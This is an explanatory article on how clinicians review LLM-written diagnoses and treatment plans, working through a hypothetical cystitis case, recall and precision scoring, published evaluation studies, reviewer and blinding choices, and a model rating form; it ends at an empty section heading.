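# Expert review of diagnoses and treatment plans written by large language models

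## What a clinician judges when reviewing an AI recommendation

In expert review of AI recommendations, clinicians read what a large language model (LLM) proposes for a patient and judge whether it is good enough to use. An LLM is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes answers to questions asked in ordinary language. Its recommendation for a patient can include possible diagnoses, examinations and tests, treatment and follow-up. Software that advises a clinician about a particular patient is called clinical decision support, and hospitals used it long before LLMs, for instance to warn when two medicines clash. Those older programs mostly applied fixed rules, which an expert could check one by one. An LLM writes free prose about any complaint without such a list of rules, so experts have to check its answers instead.

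### From a written case to a recommendation

A doctor or researcher types in a case (age, complaint, history, test results) and asks for the likely diagnoses and a treatment plan. The LLM breaks this text into short pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It adds one of the probable ones, then repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer ends.

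*A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces both the strengths and the weaknesses of medical LLMs to the way they generate text one token at a time. Each new token can draw on everything earlier in the text, so a model can connect a kidney result in the first paragraph with a drug in the last. But models are trained to produce likely continuations, which may be false. Once an answer contains the words "simple bladder infection", the treatment section follows from those words as well as from the case. Many current models generate a long stretch of working first, which leaves room to correct an early mistake, but a plan can still be consistent with a wrong initial diagnosis. Developers try to narrow the gap between likely and true text by training models further on medical text and by adding search systems that fetch relevant documents and put them into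 the input.

An LLM's information about a patient is limited to its input. Some medical models accept images and video, but many of the recommendations that clinicians review come from written text alone. In those cases, examination findings such as blood pressure, a rash or tenderness reach the LLM only if somebody wrote them down. If the note contains no temperature, the LLM can't distinguish a patient without fever from one whose temperature nobody took. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reported that researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston qualified their own favourable results by noting that their model worked from text, while clinicians also take in images, sounds and nonverbal cues.

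### One patient, part by part

In a hypothetical case, a 34-year-old woman has had two days of burning when she urinates, and she needs to urinate often and urgently. Her doctor's note records this and that she has no vaginal discharge, but nothing else.

A good answer begins with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain her symptoms, including dangerous but less likely ones. Cystitis, a bladder infection, should come first. *Therapeutic strategies for uncomplicated cystitis in women* summarises European guidelines under which her symptoms and lack of discharge make cystitis highly probable. The guidelines call cystitis "uncomplicated" only in women who are not pregnant and have no relevant urinary tract abnormality or other relevant illness. Her note doesn't include enough information to tell whether she meets these criteria. The list should also include pyelonephritis,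 a more serious infection that has spread up to the kidney, and a sexually transmitted infection, which can feel much the same.

To distinguish between these possibilities, a clinician would take her temperature, ask about pain in her side and find out whether she could be pregnant. *Ambulatory care*, a hospital guide to urinary infection, lists a urine sample for the laboratory, a pregnancy test, sexual health screening, and blood cultures if she has a fever. A family doctor might consider half of these excessive for a healthy woman with typical symptoms, and no strategy for diagnosing cystitis is generally accepted. Careful reviewers can therefore disagree about this part of a recommendation.

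If nothing alarming turns up, the final diagnosis is acute uncomplicated cystitis. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, has a separate guideline for patients with signs of kidney infection, such as fever. For patients without those signs, its one-page summary, *UTI (lower): antimicrobial prescribing* (2019), lists the antibiotic nitrofurantoin as a first choice for women like her, at 100 mg in a slow-release form twice a day for three days. This applies if their eGFR (an estimate of how well the kidneys filter the blood) is at least 45 ml/minute. Trimethoprim, 200 mg twice a day for three days, is the alternative where resistance is unlikely. *Urinary Tract Infections*, a 2026 review article, gives the course of nitrofurantoin as five days. An LLM that recommends five days would match the article but exceed the NICE course by two days, so the organisers of an expert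 review have to choose which source to score against before scoring begins.

Follow-up is the easiest part to skip. An earlier draft of the NICE summary advises the patient to seek medical help if her symptoms worsen rapidly or significantly, if they don't improve within 48 hours of taking the antibiotic, or if she becomes very unwell. This advice is important because it is how a missed kidney infection would be found.

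### How the plan for this patient can go wrong

Suppose an LLM diagnoses a woman with cystitis and prescribes nitrofurantoin at the NICE dose without mentioning fever, pregnancy or kidney function. Every statement in the answer may be correct, but it omits things it should have considered. Omissions are hard to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong, so the reviewer must already have the missing item in mind. Sha and colleagues single out omissions and false reassurance as errors whose consequences for patients can be lopsided. Asking about fever unnecessarily takes a few seconds, while failing to ask can leave a kidney infection treated at a dose meant for a bladder infection.

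A commission is a recommendation of something that should not be done. Prescribing nitrofurantoin to the same woman would be a commission if her eGFR were 30, because the drug is ruled out at that level of kidney function. Cases like this are why reviewers also judge compatibility, which means whether medicines or herbs are safe together and safe for this patient. A drug can be the correct choice at the correct dose and still be unsafe for the patient. The prescription may also be wrong for a man with the same symptoms, because nitrofurantoin does not reach useful levels in the prostate and is unsuitable until a doctor has excluded infection there.

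Other answers are harmless but too generic to use. "Start an appropriate antibiotic, drink plenty of fluids and see a doctor if symptoms persist" is true in general, but it lacks the detail somebody would need to act on it, such as a dose or an adjustment for the patient. It saves a doctor no work, yet graders who look only for errors will pass it.

A clinician also checks for hallucinations, which are details the LLM has made up. For example, the answer might include "no fever and no tenderness over the kidneys" when the note has no temperature and no record of an examination. Next-token prediction naturally produces this kind of error, since thousands of case reports on cystitis contain such a line. The invented finding hides a gap that should have prompted a question, so the answer will look thorough to a reviewer who reads it without the original note.

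Two proportions can measure part of an answer's quality. Suppose experts agree that an answer for this woman should contain eight things: cystitis as the leading diagnosis, kidney infection and sexually transmitted infection as alternatives, a question about fever, a pregnancy check, a kidney-function check, the drug with dose and duration, and advice on when to come back. An LLM's answer contains cystitis, the drug with its dose and duration, the advice on coming back, and a CT scan that she doesn't need. Its coverage, which researchers call recall, is the share of the expected items that it includes, here 3 out of 8, or 38%. Its precision is the share of its recommendations that experts consider appropriate, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. A second answer with all eight items and eight needless tests would have 100% coverage and 50% precision, so reporting only one of these figures can make a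 terse or long-winded system look better than it is. Both figures also count a missing question about fever the same as a missing mention of a less urgent alternative. The NOHARM benchmark addresses this weakness by grading possible harm.

### What high scores measure

LLMs have long been able to pass medical examinations. An examination question about this woman would state her temperature and whether she was pregnant, then list a few drugs to choose from, so the LLM would never have to notice that a fact was missing. Dominic King, who runs the health unit at Microsoft AI, made the point to Reuters: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

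King's team built a harder test, and the result is among the strongest so far. It was published on 22 October in both Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) and a paper in *Science*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system, MAI-DxO, found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

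In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues gave each participant, human or machine, two or three sentences about a patient. The participant could then ask questions and order tests before giving one final diagnosis. A second LLM, the Gatekeeper, held the full case and released a finding only on a specific request, so participants had to name a blood test rather than ask for "blood work". The published cases lacked many of the results that participants asked for. At first the Gatekeeper replied "not available", but this revealed which lines of enquiry would not lead to the diagnosis, so the team switched to invented results that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians checked 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic, none of which leaked the diagnosis.

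MAI-DxO is one LLM playing five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the others choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, watch the cost and check the quality of the panel's work. Nori and colleagues scored the results with an automated grader, an LLM that scores another system's answers against a rubric (a written list of criteria or actions). Physicians wrote the rubric, which used a Likert scale, a rating scale with ordered steps, from 1 ("completely incorrect") to 5. The researchers counted a diagnosis that scored 4 or more as correct, reasoning that the patient's care would then stay largely the same.

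The physicians were generalists working alone on cases that would normally involve specialists, so their 36% is a poor guide to what a good hospital achieves. That objection is weaker for the emergency cases, where the gap was still 33 points, so the result should not be dismissed.

That result covers only diagnosis, though. Under the rubric, the LLM would get full marks for diagnosing the woman with "acute uncomplicated cystitis" even if its plan prescribed nitrofurantoin despite her eGFR of 30. EconoTimes also noted that the simulation did not establish treatment quality or patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess.

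The Harvard and Beth Israel study came closer to practice because it included real emergency department records that the team had not tidied up. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model made a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, but the comparison covered only 76 cases. The researchers also cautioned, in Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), that a model can get the top diagnosis right and still make unnecessary suggestions, like the CT scan in the cystitis example.

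### Why clinicians still read the answers

An average of 83% over 304 cases leaves about 52 patients with the wrong diagnosis, and a doctor can't tell from the score alone whether the next patient's diagnosis is wrong. Physicians also misdiagnose patients, and *DxDirector*, a paper on another diagnostic LLM, puts the rate in ordinary practice at close to 20%. So perfection is the wrong standard, and it is more useful to know which errors a system makes, how often, and whether a clinician would catch them in time.

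Generalists solve 36% of these cases and the system solves 83%, so for rare diseases they probably shouldn't be trusted to judge its answers, at least without a specialist or a confirmed final diagnosis to compare against. But a competent doctor with the woman's record and the guideline can catch most of what could go wrong with her plan, because checking a plan is easier than producing one. The doctor can see that nobody asked about fever, that her kidneys rule out the drug, or that the answer includes an examination that never took place.

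Doctors reviewing an AI recommendation are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, especially when the system is usually right. A formal review partly protects against this by giving doctors set time and a form to fill in. Doctors in a busy clinic lack that protection, which is one reason researchers have also studied LLM advice in working clinics in Kenya. David Reich, chief clinical officer at Mount Sinai Health System in New York, who was not involved in the Harvard and Beth Israel work, told Michigan Public that the open question is how to bring such a model into clinical work in ways that improve care.

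A review runs roughly in this order. The organisers choose the cases, reviewers, comparison answers and rating form. The reviewers read each recommendation beside the original record and look first for omissions, then for whether its doses and compatibility guidance are specific enough to act on, then for wrong or muddled terminology. They grade how much harm each fault could do. The organisers test whether independent reviewers gave the same answer similar ratings before they study what happens when clinicians and patients use the advice. They then decide whether the system is safe enough to use.

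## Setting up the review: cases, comparison answers, reviewers and rating form

The choice of cases, comparison answers, reviewers and rating form can change the result of an expert review. In a study of breast cancer treatment plans in Hull, England, the ranking of two LLMs reversed when the researchers switched to a different rating form and matching prompt, although the six patients stayed the same.

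*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) examines how researchers made these choices in 71 studies in which people judged LLMs' medical answers. Of these studies, 26 covered advice for clinicians and 45 covered health information for the public. Researchers tested OpenAI's ChatGPT in 70 of the 71, Google's models in 25 and Anthropic's Claude in nine. Yang and colleagues left out 105 papers on selecting or tuning models, which may explain part of the imbalance. The studies date from 2023 to July 2025, so their scores describe models that are now out of date, but researchers still use their methods.

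### Cases

The easiest cases to obtain are vignettes, short descriptions of a patient written for the test. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used vignettes by 145 nurses in three Kenyan counties, who wrote about the kinds of patient they see. The team randomly selected up to 46 vignettes from each of twelve areas of nursing, such as child health and critical care, for a total of 507. Sampling by area guarantees some emergencies, which would be rare in a random sample of a clinic's patients. Vignettes also avoid most privacy problems, and local writers can include local constraints, such as a rural clinic that doesn't stock the usual drug.

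A vignette contains only what its writer chose to mention. In the Kenyan study, doctors checked some of the vignettes beforehand, and the team dropped those the doctors found incomplete. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes cases in which the best answer starts by asking for missing information, such as the patient's temperature.

Published cases come with a confirmed diagnosis. For *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) took 300 of them from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which Microsoft's team also used for MAI-DxO. The typical case runs to about 1,000 words, enough detail for an LLM to reason about. But journals publish cases because they are unusual, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a model can handle common conditions such as cystitis. The cases may also have been in the models' training data. Bokov and colleagues gave the models each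 article's title and identifier at the first stage, and they acknowledge that they can't separate memory from reasoning. A confirmed diagnosis also doesn't establish which treatment was best.

Real patient records, like those in the Harvard and Beth Israel study, are the closest to actual use and the least common choice. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which only 5% of studies used real patient data. Records are subject to privacy rules, and they can contain spelling mistakes and lack follow-up on outcomes. They also have gaps, and only a case with gaps can test whether an LLM notices missing information, such as that nobody examined the patient.

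In *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System*, Dhiman, Haque and colleagues at Hull (2026) recorded a hospital's breast cancer specialists re-enacting meetings about patients they had already discussed. The surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and nurses played their usual roles, and the LLM worked from a transcript of the conversation. The re-enactments kept the interruptions and unfinished thoughts of a real meeting without exposing anyone's record, but they produced only six usable cases.

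For a hospital deciding whether to use a system, the best mix of cases is probably a random sample of its own records, with any gaps left in, plus some vignettes for dangers too rare to turn up in the sample. The number of cases also matters. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies and found that the median study of clinical decision support had people judge 22 answers. If a system makes a dangerous mistake in 5% of its answers, a review of 22 random answers would miss the problem entirely about one time in three (0.95²² ≈ 32%).

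### Comparison answers

A reference answer is the plan that a good doctor should have produced. Experts write it, or take it from a guideline, before they see what the LLM proposed. It lets reviewers count what the LLM's plan left out, and it doesn't change with their mood. But many patients have more than one acceptable plan, such as a three-day or a five-day course of nitrofurantoin. If the reference answer reflects one team's preferences, reviewers will mark down any system that proposes a different but reasonable plan.

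Answers by practising physicians show what the patient would otherwise get. This is often the more useful comparison, but it is easier to get wrong because its result depends on who the physicians are and what the researchers asked them to do.

Researchers can also compare LLMs with one another, as they did in 29 of the 142 studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed. This comparison alone helps a buyer choose between products but can't show that any of them is good enough.

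Using both a reference answer and physicians' answers costs the most, but it is worth the money when the review will inform a decision about patients. Reviewers can then score the LLM and the physicians against the same reference. If the physicians also do badly, the reference may be too strict or the cases too hard.

### How a weak comparison group flatters a system

Mwaniki and colleagues describe the comparison in their Kenyan study in unusual detail. Five LLMs and a group of 51 doctors answered the nurses' vignettes. Six family physicians, each with 10 to 16 years of experience, then scored the answers without being told who or what had written them. Their form had 11 domains, each scored from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

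| Domain | Doctors | Five LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Follows medical guidelines and evidence | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Accurate, expert-level knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Clear and professional | 3.95 | 4.65–4.80 |
| Logical and coherent | 2.96 | 4.30–4.73 |
| Fits local culture, region and resources | 4.33 | up to 4.86 |
| Free of demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |
| Unlikely to cause harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
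| Any harm would be minor | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Leaves out nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Adds nothing unnecessary | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| Understands and addresses the question | 2.99 | 4.32–4.74 |

The gaps are large, and the largest is in omissions. But more than half of the 51 doctors had been working for less than a year. They wrote their answers by hand, at 10 to 15 minutes per vignette, and the researchers asked them to reply as if advising a nurse. A doctor talking to a trained nurse can leave out a lot. The researchers told the LLMs to act as "a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya". The doctors' typical answer was 100 words long, and the LLMs' typical answers ranged from 377 words for DeepSeek-R1 to 1,015 for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

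An answer ten times as long is much more likely to include the item a reviewer is looking for. The form had a domain for unnecessary content, where long answers might have lost marks, but the reviewers scored both groups about the same on it. A nurse with a patient waiting might have scored the long answers lower.

Mwaniki and colleagues make most of these points themselves. They write that they did not design the two tasks to be equivalent, and that the doctors' lower scores may reflect sensible adaptation to scarce resources. They also had good reason to choose junior doctors, who supervise nurses in many Kenyan clinics. The comparison group was therefore realistic, and the weakness lies more in the task than in the choice of doctors.

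The LLMs' own scores are still good evidence that their answers were sound, since six experienced local physicians gave them more than 4 out of 5 for guidelines, omissions and harm. The gap between the LLMs' and the doctors' scores is much weaker evidence, because its size depends on how the doctors' task was set up. A tougher comparison might remove the LLMs' lead. In *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, a study of rehabilitation after knee surgery, three senior physiotherapists scored 300-word summaries without knowing the source, and the LLMs did not outperform the experts. This is only suggestive, because summarising a document is easier than managing a patient and a small study can miss a real difference.

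Organisers can avoid most of the problem by giving the doctors the same instructions, length limit and access to references as the system. They should also recruit doctors as senior as those the patient would otherwise see. If those are newly qualified doctors, adding a few specialists' answers will show how much of the rating scale the reviewers are willing to use.

### Reviewers

Of the 71 studies that Yang and colleagues collected, 47 had five reviewers or fewer, and 22 of those had only one or two. Tam and colleagues found a median of two reviewers for decision support, the lowest of any common application, even though it carries some of the highest risks. They suspect that qualified experts are harder to find and more expensive.

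Three reviewers is a sensible minimum, or two plus a third who steps in when they differ. A single reviewer gives only one person's opinion, and two may disagree with nobody to settle it. In Kenya, the physicians worked in pairs. If their scores differed by one point, the team kept the lower one. If they differed by more, the pair discussed the answer, and a third physician decided if they still couldn't agree.

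Averages and medians work for ratings of style, but a low safety score from any one reviewer should trigger a discussion, because combining the scores can hide it. Suppose three reviewers rate a plan's safety 5, 5 and 1, because only one of them noticed that the drug is wrong for the patient's kidneys. The average is 3.7, and the median, which the rehabilitation study used, is 5, the same as if all three reviewers had thought the plan safe.

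Workload limits the size of a panel too. The Kenyan physicians had about 3,000 answers to score. If the three pairs shared them equally, each physician read about 1,000 answers in 26 days, or 39 a day without a day off, and gave each answer 11 scores. Later answers probably got less attention than the first ones. It might have been better to have the physicians read fewer answers more carefully.

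**Generalists or specialists.** The reviewers should know more about the case than the person who would use the advice. This suggests experienced family doctors for everyday primary care, as in Kenya, and specialists for complex cases. Bokov and colleagues gave their six physicians only cases within their own fields. In 19 of the 26 clinical studies that Yang and colleagues found, all the reviewers came from a single specialty. Such reviewers know their subject but share the same blind spots. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a study of bone stress injuries in athletes, used a broader panel of surgeons, sports physicians, physiotherapists and radiologists, all with at least 15 years of experience. A pharmacist is an obvious addition when a plan includes several medicines.

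Reviewers' expertise also has to match the question. Yang and colleagues found studies in which clinicians rated how understandable or empathetic an answer would be to patients, though patients are better placed to judge this.

Organisers should also keep the people who built a system from judging it. Dhiman and colleagues list two cancer clinicians from their own hospital among the authors who did the analysis and evaluation. This is common in small studies, and there is no sign that it distorted the scores, but a hospital buying a system should want outside reviewers.

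**Blinding.** A blinded reviewer doesn't know who or what wrote the answer. Without blinding, a reviewer who distrusts AI will find more faults in the LLM's answers than an enthusiast will. Of the 142 studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, only 41 (29%) reported blinding, 20 were unblinded, and 80 didn't report whether reviewers were blinded.

Reviewers may still recognize an LLM's answer after its name is removed, because LLMs often open with a friendly sentence and close with an offer of help. The researchers in the bone stress study cut those phrases. They also removed the reference lists, which kept reviewers from checking whether the sources exist. Bokov and colleagues shuffled the answers and never showed a reviewer two versions side by side. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that length and structure probably revealed who wrote some of the answers.

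A length limit partly solves this problem. *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models*, a study of patients' questions after orthopaedic surgery, limited every answer to five sentences in a fixed order. If human doctors had to follow the same template, reviewers would have far fewer clues about who wrote each answer. Organisers can also check whether the blinding worked. In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, the researchers asked participants whether they thought AI had generated each answer. If reviewers can usually tell, the organisers should report that along with the scores.

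Reviewers still need the patient's original record, however, to catch invented findings.

### The rating form

The simplest rating form is a single mark for overall impression. It is quick to fill in and captures a reviewer's sense that something is wrong, but it doesn't show what to fix, and a well-written answer can get a high mark even if it omits a check of kidney function.

Scales by dimension are the usual alternative. Among the 26 clinical studies in the review by Yang and colleagues, 11 used a five-point Likert scale. Across all 71, 23 used a rubric that the researchers had made up themselves, and only two used an established instrument. Yang and colleagues sorted the many labels into six indicators:

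- accuracy: whether the answer is correct and agrees with guidelines
- relevance: whether it addresses the question and the patient, and is practical
- completeness: whether it covers the essentials
- clarity: whether the reader can understand it
- safety: whether it could cause harm or confusion, and gives warnings
- consistency: whether it agrees with itself and stays the same when asked again

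Studies often used the same word to mean different things. Yang and colleagues had to classify "usefulness" as relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on the study, and five studies gave no definitions. A greater concern for reviewing treatment plans is that only two of the 26 clinical studies scored the potential for harm, and only one of the 71 studies scored whether the answer gave suitable warnings.

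Checklists are the third option, and only two of the 71 studies used one. The reviewer answers yes or no to specific items, such as whether the plan asks about pregnancy. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, used criteria that experts wrote for each case. An automated grader judged every item separately and gave a short reason. In one part of the work, each answer had 30 criteria. Anyone who doubts a score can look up the item behind it. But writing 30 criteria per case takes expert time, and a checklist gives no credit for good ideas its writers didn't anticipate.

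For most reviews, any rating form needs a "cannot judge" box. Without one, reviewers who lack the expertise to judge an answer will tend to pick the middle of the scale.

### QUEST, an earlier attempt at a standard

In 2024, Tam and colleagues proposed a framework called QUEST to make such reviews more consistent. It is named after the initials of its five principles: quality of information, understanding and reasoning, expression style, safety, and trust. These cover 17 dimensions, with definitions and sample questions from earlier studies. For example, a reviewer might judge whether "the differential diagnoses were all plausible", or whether the answer contains potentially harmful information. The framework also divides the work into three stages: planning; rating, with a procedure for settling disagreements; and scoring and review.

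Other researchers used QUEST, but each team changed it. The bone stress study kept seven dimensions, and the rehabilitation study kept only the five headings. In *Four general‐purpose large language models*, three knee surgeons scored 13 dimensions from 1 to 5, and the team averaged the scores into one number. A plan that scored 1 for harm and 5 for everything else would average 4.7. The study of questions after orthopaedic surgery mixed five-point scales with yes-or-no items and gave reviewers written definitions for the scores. *Accuracy and Knowledge Base Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3*, a study of weight-loss surgery, covered only part of QUEST and assessed safety only by whether the answer was correct. Two studies that both cite QUEST may therefore have measured quite different things.

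Later tools have focused on the quality of studies rather than of individual answers. CHART is a checklist of what researchers should report when they test chatbots that give health advice. In April 2026, Ye and colleagues published a tool for judging how far a study's design could have biased its result. It covers the questions, the reference answers, the LLM's answers, the evaluators and the outcomes. When pairs of physicians tried it on 16 studies without training, they agreed on 86% of the judgements. They agreed least, on 69%, about how researchers had selected the LLM's answers. Researchers can easily introduce bias at this step by asking the same question several times and keeping the best answer. Organisers should decide beforehand how many times to ask, and keep the first answer unless they plan to score them all.

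Yang and colleagues concluded in 2026 that the field still lacked a common standard. They recommended written definitions and example answers for each score, and practice sessions before scoring begins.

### The breast cancer instrument

The reference answer in Dhiman and colleagues' study was the plan that the specialists agreed at the meeting. They tested two LLMs. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, ran on a small computer inside the hospital's network, and ChatGPT-5.2 ran in the cloud. For each patient, a model received the case description without the treatment decision, along with passages from the NICE guidelines, and wrote a plan.

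Reviewers first listed every intervention in the team's plan and every intervention in the LLM's plan. For each of the LLM's interventions, they then answered up to three questions:

1. Does it match one in the team's plan?
2. If not, is it a real clinical intervention or an invented one?
3. If not, could it still be appropriate for this patient?

Finally, they recorded whether the LLM's plan contained everything in the team's plan, and listed what was missing.

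These answers are converted to numbers by division. Suppose the team's plan has five interventions and the LLM proposes six, of which three match. Of the other three, one doesn't exist, one is real but wrong for this patient, and one is a reasonable alternative. Precision is 3 out of 6, or 50%, recall is 3 out of 5, or 60%, and the hallucination rate is 1 out of 6, or 17%. Dhiman and colleagues also used the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of matches by the number of distinct interventions across both lists. In this example it is 3 out of 8, or 38%, and it falls if the LLM adds too much or leaves too much out.

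They prompted the model in two ways, either to propose a plan directly or to set out the reasoning behind the decision first.

| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | Miss rate | Invented | Extras judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, direct | 27% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 78% |
| ChatGPT-5.2, direct | 29% | 61% | 22% | 0% | 68% |
| MedGemma, reasoning first | 44% | 44% | 28% | 6% | 53% |
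| ChatGPT-5.2, reasoning first | 42% | 56% | 33% | 12% | 47% |

MedGemma's precision was 27%, but this counts only suggestions that matched the team's plan. Reviewers judged 78% of its other suggestions appropriate, so counting both, roughly 84% of what it proposed was acceptable. The third question on the form shows this difference, and any review that scores against a single reference plan should include a similar question.

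In the table, recall and the miss rate, which is the share of the team's interventions that the LLM left out, should add up to 100%, but they add up to between 66% and 89%. The reviewers probably counted partial matches, such as the right type of surgery without the detail, as neither matches nor misses. A rating form needs a rule for partial matches, and the organisers should check sums like this one after the first few cases.

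Dhiman and colleagues then tried a checklist of 66 possible interventions, from biopsy to specific drug types. Two oncology experts marked each one as yes, no or not enough information for each patient, and the LLMs filled in the same list. With this method, the experts had to label six cases once instead of reading 24 free-text plans, and a computer could compare the answers.

The order of the models reversed on this form. MedGemma found 32% of the interventions that the experts had marked yes, and ChatGPT-5.2 found 14%. The prompt changed along with the form, so the form may not be the only cause. The percentages also come from a small sample, and work out to 14 and 6 correct interventions out of 44, across six patients. When the researchers counted "not enough information" as a yes instead of a no, ChatGPT-5.2 was slightly ahead again, with 91% against 83%.

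Overall accuracy was even less useful. MedGemma scored 84% and ChatGPT-5.2 scored 81%, but 352 of the 396 entries were not a yes, so a program that answered no to everything would have scored 89%. Recall and precision on the yes items are more informative when most options on a long checklist are irrelevant. The scoring also weighted every item equally, although Dhiman and colleagues point out that missing chemotherapy and missing an armpit biopsy are unlikely to have the same consequences.

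### Scoring the parts of a plan separately

A plan can be strong in one part and weak in another. In *AI Consilium*, an LLM plays several specialists who each write an opinion on a case and then agree on a joint report. Bokov and colleagues had physicians separately score a specialist's reasoning, the same specialist's opinion, and the joint report. The physicians rated each from 0 to 3 on the same eight criteria, including the use of facts, the differential diagnosis, management and safety.

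When the models had to fill in a structured template, their management scores rose from 2.44 to 2.74 while their overall scores hardly changed, so an overall score alone would have hidden the gain. These figures come from an automated grader that the team tuned on the physicians' ratings, so they are less certain than the physicians' own ratings. The gain makes sense, though, because a template with a box for treatment makes it harder to leave treatment out.

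The form also limits the scores of reports that contain invented facts, so that fluent writing can't make up for them. If the final report contains a made-up finding that matters clinically, it scores 0 for factual accuracy. If the diagnosis or treatment rests on that finding, that part scores at most 1. In the cystitis case, an invented "no fever" would bring the score for factual accuracy to 0. If the LLM had used it to rule out a kidney infection, the differential diagnosis would score at most 1, however sensible it looked.

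### A short model form

The form below is a starting point for a review of treatment plans. Each question has a four-point scale instead of a five-point one, because reviewers in several studies struggled to tell neighbouring scores apart, and an even number of points prevents them from choosing a middle score. Higher scores are always better, so a high score for harm means less harm. The examples come from the case of the 34-year-old woman with cystitis.

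| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Leaves out the most likely diagnosis or an emergency | Leaves out something that could change treatment, such as asking about fever | Leaves out only items that would not change treatment today | Includes everything on the expected list |
| **Specificity** | Names no treatment: "start an appropriate antibiotic" | Names the drug but not the dose or the duration | Gives drug, dose and duration, but doesn't adjust them to the patient | Also adjusts to the patient, for example by checking kidney function before nitrofurantoin |
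| **Terminology** | A wrong term changes the diagnosis or treatment, such as "pyelonephritis" for a bladder infection | A vague term could mislead, such as "urinary infection" where the bladder or kidney matters | A term is dated or clumsy, but its meaning is clear | Terms are correct and consistent |
| **Harm if followed** | Could cause death or lasting injury | Could make the patient worse or delay needed treatment | Could cause inconvenience, such as a needless test | No foreseeable harm |

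Below the table, the form should ask whether the answer contains any finding that is not in the record, which sentence or missing item led to each score below 3, and whether the reviewer thinks a person or an AI wrote the answer. Each row of the table also needs a "cannot judge" box.

A plan might diagnose cystitis and prescribe nitrofurantoin at the NICE dose and duration, but never mention fever, pregnancy or kidney function. It would score 1 for coverage, 2 for specificity, 3 for terminology and 1 for harm. The organisers should report these scores separately, because the average of 1.75 would obscure the low scores for coverage and harm, which are the two that matter.

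Reviewers should write the expected list for each case before they see any answers. They should then score about ten practice answers together, rewrite any definition they interpret differently, and leave the practice answers out of the final results. Another field will need different examples, and a review of traditional Chinese medicine would need its own terminology row.

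## Finding what the advice leaves out

Most errors in an LLM's recommendations are probably omissions. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 LLMs on the records of 405 patients with a cancer of the upper throat, scoring each answer against a list of items specific to that patient. For 29 of the 30 models, omitted items outnumbered incorrect ones. The NOHARM benchmark also found that most severe errors were omissions.

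An omission can take three forms:

- The record contains a finding, and the answer ignores it.
- The record lacks a finding, and the answer doesn't ask for it.
- The answer never proposes a diagnosis, test or follow-up step that the patient needs.

Advice for the 34-year-old woman with cystitis could leave something out in three ways. If her record includes an eGFR of 30 and the LLM prescribes nitrofurantoin, it has ignored a finding. If the record has no eGFR and the LLM prescribes the drug without requesting one, it has failed to gather needed information. If it never mentions a possible kidney infection, it has left out a diagnosis. Each kind of omission calls for a different check and often a different correction.

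### Writing the expected list

A fluent answer makes its own contents seem like the whole subject, which is why the expected list comes first. A workable procedure for writing it has five steps:

1. Cut the record off at the moment of the decision. Zhang and colleagues removed everything that doctors learned later, so that hindsight could not creep into the scoring.
2. Have two clinicians write their lists separately, then merge them and note which items only one of them included.
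3. Mark each item as essential or supporting. An item is essential if leaving it out could change the diagnosis or the treatment.
4. Write down the acceptable equivalents. A test of urine and a test of blood may both settle whether a woman is pregnant.
5. Label each item as a finding in the record, a finding to ask for, or something to propose.

The third and fourth steps follow *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026). On its five-point scale for completeness, an answer that lacks one critical component scores 2, while one that lacks only supporting steps scores 3. The rubric also gives credit for reasoning that reaches the same decision in a different way. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers apply this scale consistently, but separating critical from supporting items is sensible because it keeps many trivial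 omissions from outweighing one dangerous omission.

Lists like this take time to write. Zhang and colleagues used about 19 items per decision and more than 17,000 in total. They made this manageable with templates that set the requirements for each stage of care and leave blanks for the patient's details. A clinic reviewing cystitis plans could put fever, pregnancy and kidney function in the template and fill in each woman's allergies and medicines by hand.

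### Findings in the record that the answer ignores

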